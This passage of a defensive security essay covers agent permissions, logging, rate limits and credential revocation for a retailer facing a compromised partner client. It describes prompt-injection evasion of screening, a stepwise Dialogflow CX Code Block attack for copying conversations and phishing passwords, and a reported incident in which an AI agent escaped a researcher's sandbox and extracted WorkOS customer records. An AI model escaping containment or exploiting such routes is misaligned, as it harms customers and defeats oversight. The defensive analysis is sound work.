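A compromised portal can therefore get around Progent's task policies the same way it gets around the tool lists discussed earlier, for example by asking for a customer's phone number. In the AgentDojo tests, Shi and colleagues also allowed every task to use non-sensitive, read-only tools, which is safe only if the replies go to an honest user.

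Tallam and Miller propose screening the first message for suspicious links and phrases that try to override instructions. The portal's question about a phone number would contain neither.

Progent also lets a company write "generic policies", which suit this case better. They apply to every task, and no policy derived from a request can undo their prohibitions. The retailer could forbid customer lookups in all portal sessions, whatever request the portal sends. Shi and colleagues deliberately set no such prohibitions in their AgentDojo tests, so their 1.0% result doesn't show how well these work. Manually written rules did reduce attack success to 0% on ASB.

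*aiAuthZ* (2026) illustrates why the content of a rule can matter more than the caller's identity. The system checks who is making each request, but in its banking test the planted instruction and the honest user shared one identity, so a list of approved payees blocked the planted instruction instead. A compromised client poses the same problem because the attacker uses the real partner's credentials.

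### Do agents need broad access?

An agent is useful partly because it can handle requests its builders didn't foresee. Each limit may block some of those requests, and a company that finds its agent unhelpful may respond by giving it access to everything.

Some experiments support this worry. In aiAuthZ's test, the strict list of payees reduced completed tasks from 100% to 80% because it blocked one legitimate payment to a new recipient. The list did not reduce successful attacks, since both models, released in 2026, already resisted the attack. The exact percentages mean little with only 20 cases per condition, but paying someone for the first time is an ordinary request.

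*INFUSE* (2026) reports much larger losses. Its adaptation of Progent reduced completed tasks by 64% to 75% on three of four models, compared with no defence. Its adaptation of CaMeL's main idea reduced them less but hardly changed how often attacks succeeded. The paper limits these conclusions to its own versions of the two defences, which controlled shell commands. A single shell command can do almost anything, so it is hard to write a rule that allows the useful ones and blocks the rest. The retailer's "parcel status" action doesn't have this problem.

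Results for the same design also vary with the model. *AutoDojo* (2026) tested CaMeL and a similar system, DRIFT, on five models. Attack success usually stayed below 3%, but the share of legitimate tasks completed ranged from about 26% to 67%.

By contrast, agents kept nearly all their usefulness in Progent, where permissions were written for a single task, and in Shavit's comparison, where they chose their tools at the start of each task. Shavit's figures also suggest that restricting tools can reduce usefulness less than detecting attacks does. A classifier that screened for planted instructions reduced attack success to 7.9%, nearly as low as the tool filter did, but agents then completed only 42.1% of legitimate tasks, far fewer than with the filter.

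These results suggest that an agent may need broad access over a month but rarely needs it for a single task. The case for per-task permissions is good when tools have clear, limited functions but weak when one tool can do everything. There is less evidence about permissions that expire, because the experiments above varied what an agent could do, not how long it could do it.

A company facing a compromised client should base the expiry on something the client doesn't write. The retailer could give the portal's agent access to a customer's record only while that customer has an open delivery. If a delivery takes four days on average, 40,000 open deliveries mean about 10,000 new customers a day. Without expiry, the account would gain access to about 1,000,000 customers' records in 100 days, assuming nobody orders twice. With expiry, it would never have access to more than about 40,000 at once,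 although an attacker who stays longer could copy each day's new records.

Shoppers would no longer get answers about a parcel that arrived yesterday. Keeping records open for a week after delivery would solve most of this, but would raise the number of customers exposed to about 110,000, still only 5.5% of the retailer's total. The retailer should also cap how long each delivery's record can stay open. The delivery company probably reports when parcels arrive, so an attacker inside its systems might keep records open by withholding those reports.

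### Agents that share an environment

The calculation so far treats each agent separately. If the retailer gives the portal its own agent with narrow permissions, the attacker should not be able to reach the website's agent. A flaw in Dialogflow CX, which Google fixed in 2026, shows how this separation can fail.

Developers can add custom Python code to a Dialogflow agent in "Code Blocks", for example to check a customer's input. Varonis' *Rogue Agent* (2026) describes how the security firm's researchers used this feature in their own Google Cloud account. All agents with Code Blocks in one project (Google's unit for grouping a customer's cloud resources) ran that code in the same Google-managed environment. The attack worked as follows:

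1. Someone with permission to edit one agent adds a Code Block that replaces a file in the shared environment. Every agent's Code Blocks run through this file.
2. The attacker restores the original Code Block. The agent looks normal in the developer's console, but the altered file keeps running.
3. Whenever any agent in the project runs a Code Block, the altered file can copy the conversation to the attacker.
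4. It can also make the agent send messages that the attacker has written, such as a request to enter a password again.

Google lets customers grant permission to edit a single agent, but in this case that permission also gave control over the others. The shared environment was outside the perimeter Google offers to keep customer data from leaving, and it could connect freely to the internet. Google's logs did not record the replaced file or the added code.

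Varonis reported the flaw in November 2025. Google issued a first fix in April 2026 and finished the repair in June. In Axios' *Google patched AI chatbot flaw that could have exposed customer conversations*, Google said it knew of no customer compromise, and Varonis had found no exploitation.

A compromised client that could only send messages couldn't have used this route, because the attacker needed to be an insider or to have taken over a developer's account (The Hacker News, 2026). If the retailer let the delivery company's developers maintain the portal's agent in the same project as the website's agent, one stolen developer login would expose conversations with both agents, even though the portal's agent had no permission to read customer records.

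Varonis demonstrated stealing conversations, not querying the databases behind the agents, so the attacker wouldn't get all 2,000,000 records at once this way. If 3,000 shoppers a day discussed their accounts with the website's agent, the attacker could copy those conversations and try to collect the shoppers' passwords.

Saltzer and Schroeder's list also includes least common mechanism, the principle that users should share as little machinery as possible because a fault in a shared part affects everyone who depends on it. The retailer could have applied this principle by putting the portal's agent in a separate Google Cloud project, which would have given its Code Blocks a separate environment. It would then have had two projects to maintain, and it would still have had to trust Google to keep them apart, since customers couldn't inspect the environment.

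## Noticing misuse and cutting a client off

Even in the set-up with the narrowest permissions, an attacker who controls the delivery portal can read the status of 50,000 parcels until the retailer notices and cuts off the portal's access.

Misuse is hard to notice because the token is genuine, the action is permitted and the message may be ordinary. The database log may show only that the agent's account read a customer record, which happens thousands of times a day. McCabe and Feminella (2026), in *Klue Integration Abused in Salesforce Data Theft*, write that companies usually monitor outside integrations' accounts far less closely than employees' accounts. They think this is why the automated queries in the Klue case could run for about a day without setting off the usual alarms.

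### Tracing a lookup back to a client

To investigate a suspicious lookup, the retailer needs to know which client opened the session and for which shopper, which topic and action the agent chose, and which record the action accessed. Agentforce stores most of this in linked tables, which Salesforce calls data model objects (DMOs).

Salesforce's session table has the start and end times, the channel, the participant who started the session and the context variables (*AI Agent Session DMO*). Another table lists everyone who took part, including the agent and its version (*AI Agent Session Participant DMO*). Each turn of the conversation has a row with the topic and a trace identifier (*AI Agent Interaction DMO*). Each step within a turn also has a row, with the action's name, its input and output, any error, and the variables before and after it ran (*AI Agent Interaction Step DMO*).

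The trace identifier connects the conversation to the operations behind it. *Agent Platform Tracing* (Scott, 2026) describes a feature that saves each model call, flow and piece of Apex code as a "span" linked to the span that started it. A span can show which table a flow queried and how many rows the query affected. The feature only records activity after a company switches it on, so switching it on after an attack won't show what happened during the attack.

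| What the retailer needs | Where Agentforce stores it | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Client | Login log, by application name | The session table has no field for it |
| Session | Session identifier in the session, turn and step tables | The login log has to be matched by account and time |
| End user | Session owner, or a customer number in a variable | Only as reliable as the check behind it |
| Topic | Turn and step tables | Sometimes "not set" when one agent coordinates several |
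| Action | Step table | Few |
| Record | The step's input and output | No separate field for the record's identifier |

The most serious gap is that the session table's published fields include neither the client application nor its network address. Salesforce does record a client address in the log described in its *Sfdc Ui Agent Intrctn Event Log DMO*, but according to its *UiAgentInteractionEventLog*, that log covers only Salesforce's own screens, its mobile app and the preview in its agent builder. A log of individual actions, described in Salesforce's *Invocable Action Event Type*, has a field for the API caller. Salesforce fills in that field only when a program calls the action through the REST API, so it is probably empty when an agent chooses the action.

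The random key that a client supplies for Salesforce's logs doesn't reliably identify the client, because a compromised client can choose misleading keys. If the retailer gives each client its own agent, the agent's name in the participant table identifies the client. Alternatively, the retailer could route all clients through its own gateway and log the token's owner, the network address and the session identifier for each call. The retailer would have to maintain the gateway, but could also use it to limit or block a client's requests.

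Other companies record more of this in one place. According to *Audit log events for agents*, GitHub's ordinary audit log marks actions by agents and includes the agent's session identifier. SecureAuth's *Investigate agent activity* describes entries that name both the agent, as the actor, and the accountable person. But if a compromised client supplied the person's identity, the entry may name an innocent shopper.

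Logs also arrive late and expire. According to Salesforce's *An Architect’s Guide to Event Monitoring*, log files can take up to an hour to arrive, and logs that a company can query directly take 25 to 45 minutes. The paid service keeps log files for up to a year, while the free tier offers seven types of log and keeps them for one day. Salesforce's *Export Agentforce Session Tracing Data (Beta)* describes a tool for sending agent sessions to outside monitoring software. It exports one session per request, and only sessions that began in the previous 72 hours. The retailer should therefore copy its logs continuously. The copies need as much protection as the database, because the agent's outputs include customer data.

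### Signals in the Drift and Klue logs

The internet infrastructure company Cloudflare (2025) published a detailed timeline of what the Drift thieves did in its Salesforce system. They first logged in on 12 August 2025 and listed the types of records in the system. Over the next two days they counted accounts, contacts and users, studied how staff handled support cases, and looked up the limit on API calls. On 17 August they logged in from a new address and exported the text of the support cases in just over three minutes. They then deleted the export job, but Cloudflare reconstructed the theft from other logs.

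Cloudflare therefore had more than four days to notice the preparation and about three minutes to notice the export. It missed both and first heard of the problem from Salesforce and Salesloft on 23 August, six days after the export. Datadog Security Labs, the research team of a monitoring company, says the main window for containing such an attack is after the attacker explores a system and before they extract its data.

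In the Klue case, the same team found bursts of failed requests alongside the successful ones. Datadog Security Labs' *Detecting the Klue supply chain attack in Salesforce instances* (2026) attributes the failures to broad queries of tables that were too large, required a filter, or were closed to the account. Salesforce returns at most 2,000 records per request, so the scripts also had to request further batches repeatedly. The logins came from infrastructure "entirely inconsistent with Klue's legitimate footprint", according to Obsidian Security's *The Trusted Integration That Wasn't*.

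Some of these signals would also appear if an attacker used an agent.

| Signal | In the Drift and Klue cases | In agent sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar address | New addresses at login | Carries over, unless the attacker works from the client's own servers |
| Volume per client | Nearly 1,000 queries in 15 minutes | Carries over, but a slow theft may not stand out |
| Failed calls | Bursts of errors | Carries over in part, since a wrong guess may produce no error |
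| Listing and counting tables | Several days of it at Cloudflare | Mostly disappears if the agent's actions are narrow |
| Fetching batch after batch | Repeated requests for 2,000 records | Disappears if each action returns one record |

Salesforce's *Ai Agent Session Log DMO* describes a newer Agentforce log that sorts warnings and errors into categories such as authorisation, guardrails and tools. Counting only errors would miss some probing, so the retailer should also count empty results to catch someone guessing postcodes. In Scott's sample trace, a flow that looked up an account and found nothing still has the status "OK", and the error appears only on the action that called it. The retailer's "parcel status" action might treat a wrong postcode as an ordinary "no match" and produce no error.

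Conversations also contain signs of misuse that data-API logs don't, such as a session with questions about many different people. An attacker can avoid this sign by opening a new session for each person, so the retailer should also count the different people each client looks up in a day and compare them with the people the client has reason to ask about.

Suppose the portal normally sends 5,000 questions a day, and about 20 of them concern customers with no open delivery. An attacker adds 200 questions about customers from a stolen list, none of whom has an open delivery. Total volume rises by 4%, which a busy day could easily explain, but questions about customers with no open delivery rise from 20 to 220. The attacker could hide by asking only about customers with open deliveries, but would then get fewer people's data.

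A client's first use of a topic is an even earlier signal. If the portal has sent only parcel questions for a year, its first request to change an address is worth an alert. A tightly scoped agent wouldn't have an address-change topic, so the retailer should watch for a rise in messages that match no topic.

Salesforce's paid monitoring can detect unusual API activity by comparing it with the account's history. Its guide lists anomaly categories for logins, API use, reports and guest users, but none for agent conversations. If ten clients' sessions run under one agent account, a change in one client's behaviour may also go unnoticed in the combined history.

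### The WorkOS incident

In October 2026 an AI agent copied customer records from WorkOS, the login and permissions company. A security researcher was running the agent in hacking benchmarks with ARTEX, a framework for automated attacks, when it escaped its isolated test environment. The agent took the records through a tool that WorkOS's sales staff used to look up accounts, which combined data from the company's CRM, customer support and communication systems. WorkOS's *Update for October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026) calls the tool an "internal application" and doesn't describe it as an AI agent.

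WorkOS identified four gaps:

1. The tool's API was open to the internet, though only staff should have been able to reach it.
2. The API accepted a predictable credential that developers were supposed to use only on their own machines.
3. The API had no rate limit, so the agent could extract records in bulk with rapid requests.
4. Monitoring didn't detect the intrusion soon enough. The first confirmed access was on 25 October, and the bulk retrieval took place on 30 October. An employee noticed unusually high use of a connected system later that day, after the retrieval had ended.

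Like the retailer's agent, the tool sat between a caller and the databases. Staff first noticed the extra CRM queries, then had to trace them back to the tool. The volume of queries revealed the misuse only because the intruder worked quickly on the last day. An intruder who took the same records evenly over five days might have gone unnoticed for longer.

The stolen data included business contacts, account histories and excerpts from sales and support conversations. The researcher came forward after WorkOS's first notice, told the company they had deleted the data without sharing it, and supplied evidence, which an outside forensics firm matched to the logs. WorkOS doesn't say how many customers were affected. According to Bot Mutiny's *WorkOS Says AI Agent Escaped Researcher's Sandbox and Pulled Customer Records* (2026), WorkOS is adding alerts for unusual access patterns and now regularly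 tests its internet-facing systems with ARTEX.

### How much an attacker takes before the cut-off

A simple calculation gives the largest loss to expect. If a client can get *k* records per call and make *c* calls an hour for *t* hours before the company cuts it off, then

*Records taken* = min(*k* × *c* × *t*, |*Reach*|),

where |*Reach*| is the number of records in the session's reach. WorkOS hasn't published its intruder's rates, but its five days make a useful example. At one record per call and 60 calls an hour, five days yield 7,200 records.

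| Records per call | Calls per hour | Time to cut-off | Reach | Records taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 5 days | 2,000,000 | 7,200 |
| 1 | 60 | 1 hour | 2,000,000 | 60 |
| 50 | 60 | 5 days | 2,000,000 | 360,000 |
| 1 | 36,000 | 5 days | 2,000,000 | 2,000,000 |
| 1 | 36,000 | 5 days | 50,000 | 50,000 |

A hundred simultaneous sessions, at ten seconds per reply, would make 36,000 calls an hour. They would finish in a little over two days, so discovering the theft after three days would be no better than discovering it after five.

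A rate limit should apply to the whole client, because an attacker can get around a per-session limit by opening more sessions. It should also count records, since one call to a broad action may return dozens.

The limit has to leave room for honest traffic. The portal's 5,000 daily questions average about 208 an hour, so a limit of 60 would block most of them. If the retailer allows 500 an hour to cover busy periods, an attacker could use the remaining 292 without disturbing honest shoppers and make about 35,000 lookups in five days. A separate limit for unusual requests would help more. If the portal could look up only ten customers without an open delivery each hour, an attacker could reach at most 1,200 such customers in five days.

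Alerts can't replace such limits. With a 45-minute log delay, an attacker making 36,000 calls an hour would have 27,000 records before the retailer could query the first log entry. At 60 calls an hour, the attacker would have 45.

### Making stolen credentials less useful

Short lifetimes limit how long a thief can use a copied token. Gupta's *Token Management for AI Agents* recommends 5 to 15 minutes for agents, but access tokens for Oracle's marketing software Eloqua last eight hours. According to Oracle's *Product Notice*, requesting a new token stopped cancelling the old one in May 2026, so several can be live at once. But a short lifetime doesn't help if the thief has the client's key and secret, because they can keep requesting new tokens.

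Binding a token to a cryptographic key makes the copied string useless by itself. One method is DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession):

1. The client creates a private key, which it keeps, and a matching public key, which it sends when it requests a token.
2. The login server puts a fingerprint of the public key in the token.
3. For every API call, the client uses its private key to sign a short statement that includes the web address and the time.
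4. The API checks that the signature matches the fingerprint, and rejects the call if it doesn't.

Mutual TLS does much the same with a certificate, which the client presents when it opens the encrypted connection. Gupta recommends either method, together with refresh tokens that change on every use. A refresh token is a longer-lived string that a client exchanges for new access tokens. With this change, a stolen copy stops working once the real client has used the token.

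Key binding would help against a thief who found a token in a log or in a supplier's cloud storage. It fails if the private key was stored with the token, so the client should keep the key in hardware that never releases it. An attacker who controls the portal's running code can still make it sign requests, but only while they remain on the portal's servers.

Address restrictions have a similar limit, and they can block legitimate clients. After its breach, Composio restricted customers' API keys to addresses that each organisation had used in the two weeks before the incident. Customers whose addresses changed then got errors with valid keys, and Composio told those without fixed addresses to create keys with no address restriction.

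Giving each client its own credential limits the damage from a theft and makes the response easier, though it doesn't prevent the theft. If the delivery portal and nine other partners shared one secret, the retailer would have to disconnect all ten to stop one attacker. It might hesitate on weak evidence, and *t* would grow while it decided.

### The order of a cut-off

Changing the portal's secret stops it from requesting new tokens, but existing tokens and sessions may keep working. The retailer should close the fastest routes first:

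1. **Disable the accounts.** Disabling the client's Run As account should close the data API, where an attacker can finish an export in minutes. Disabling the user of the portal's own agent should stop the actions in live sessions, including those with bypassUser set to true. If the portal shares an agent with the website, this also takes the website's support offline.
2. **Revoke the refresh tokens, then the access tokens.** McCabe and Feminella warn that resetting a password doesn't end access if the attacker still has a refresh token. A client that logs in with a key and secret may have no refresh token, but one that logs users in often does.
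3. **Disable the client's entry and secret**, so that it can't request new tokens.
4. **End the live sessions.** The session table shows which ones have no end time.
5. **Try the old credentials.** The retailer should test an old token, an old refresh token and an old session, and confirm that all three fail.
6. **Replace other exposed secrets.** Cloudflare found 104 of its own API tokens in the stolen support cases and replaced them all. Nudge Security's *Klue breach exposes Salesforce data across the SaaS supply chain* (2026) advises customers to revoke a compromised supplier's tokens on every connected platform, not only Salesforce.
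7. **Reconnect with new credentials** once the partner has found and closed the way in.

The accounts come first partly because a company may be unable to cancel an access token. *Invalidating an Access Token after User Logout* warns that Auth0's JWT access tokens remain valid until they expire. Saxo Bank limits its tokens to about 20 minutes for the same reason. The Agent API also uses JWTs, and Salesforce's set-up guide doesn't say whether a revoked one stops working immediately. The retailer should find out before an emergency.

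A company should revoke a client's tokens before deleting the client's entry, because deleting the entry first may remove the ordinary way to cancel them. Composio warned customers that deleting a connection in its product didn't necessarily invalidate the token at the service that issued it. For some connections, Google refused to revoke a token that still worked, either because an administrator had approved the application for a whole organisation or because someone had already deleted or disabled the application's OAuth entry.

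Composio said it couldn't revoke some connections, which it put at under 5%. It also said it couldn't revoke most connections that used API keys, so the 5% may refer only to OAuth connections. It asked customers' users to replace those keys and contacted more than 50 other providers for help. Mintlify, which had built features on Composio, revoked its own credentials but said only that it had "attempted to revoke" its customers' credentials.
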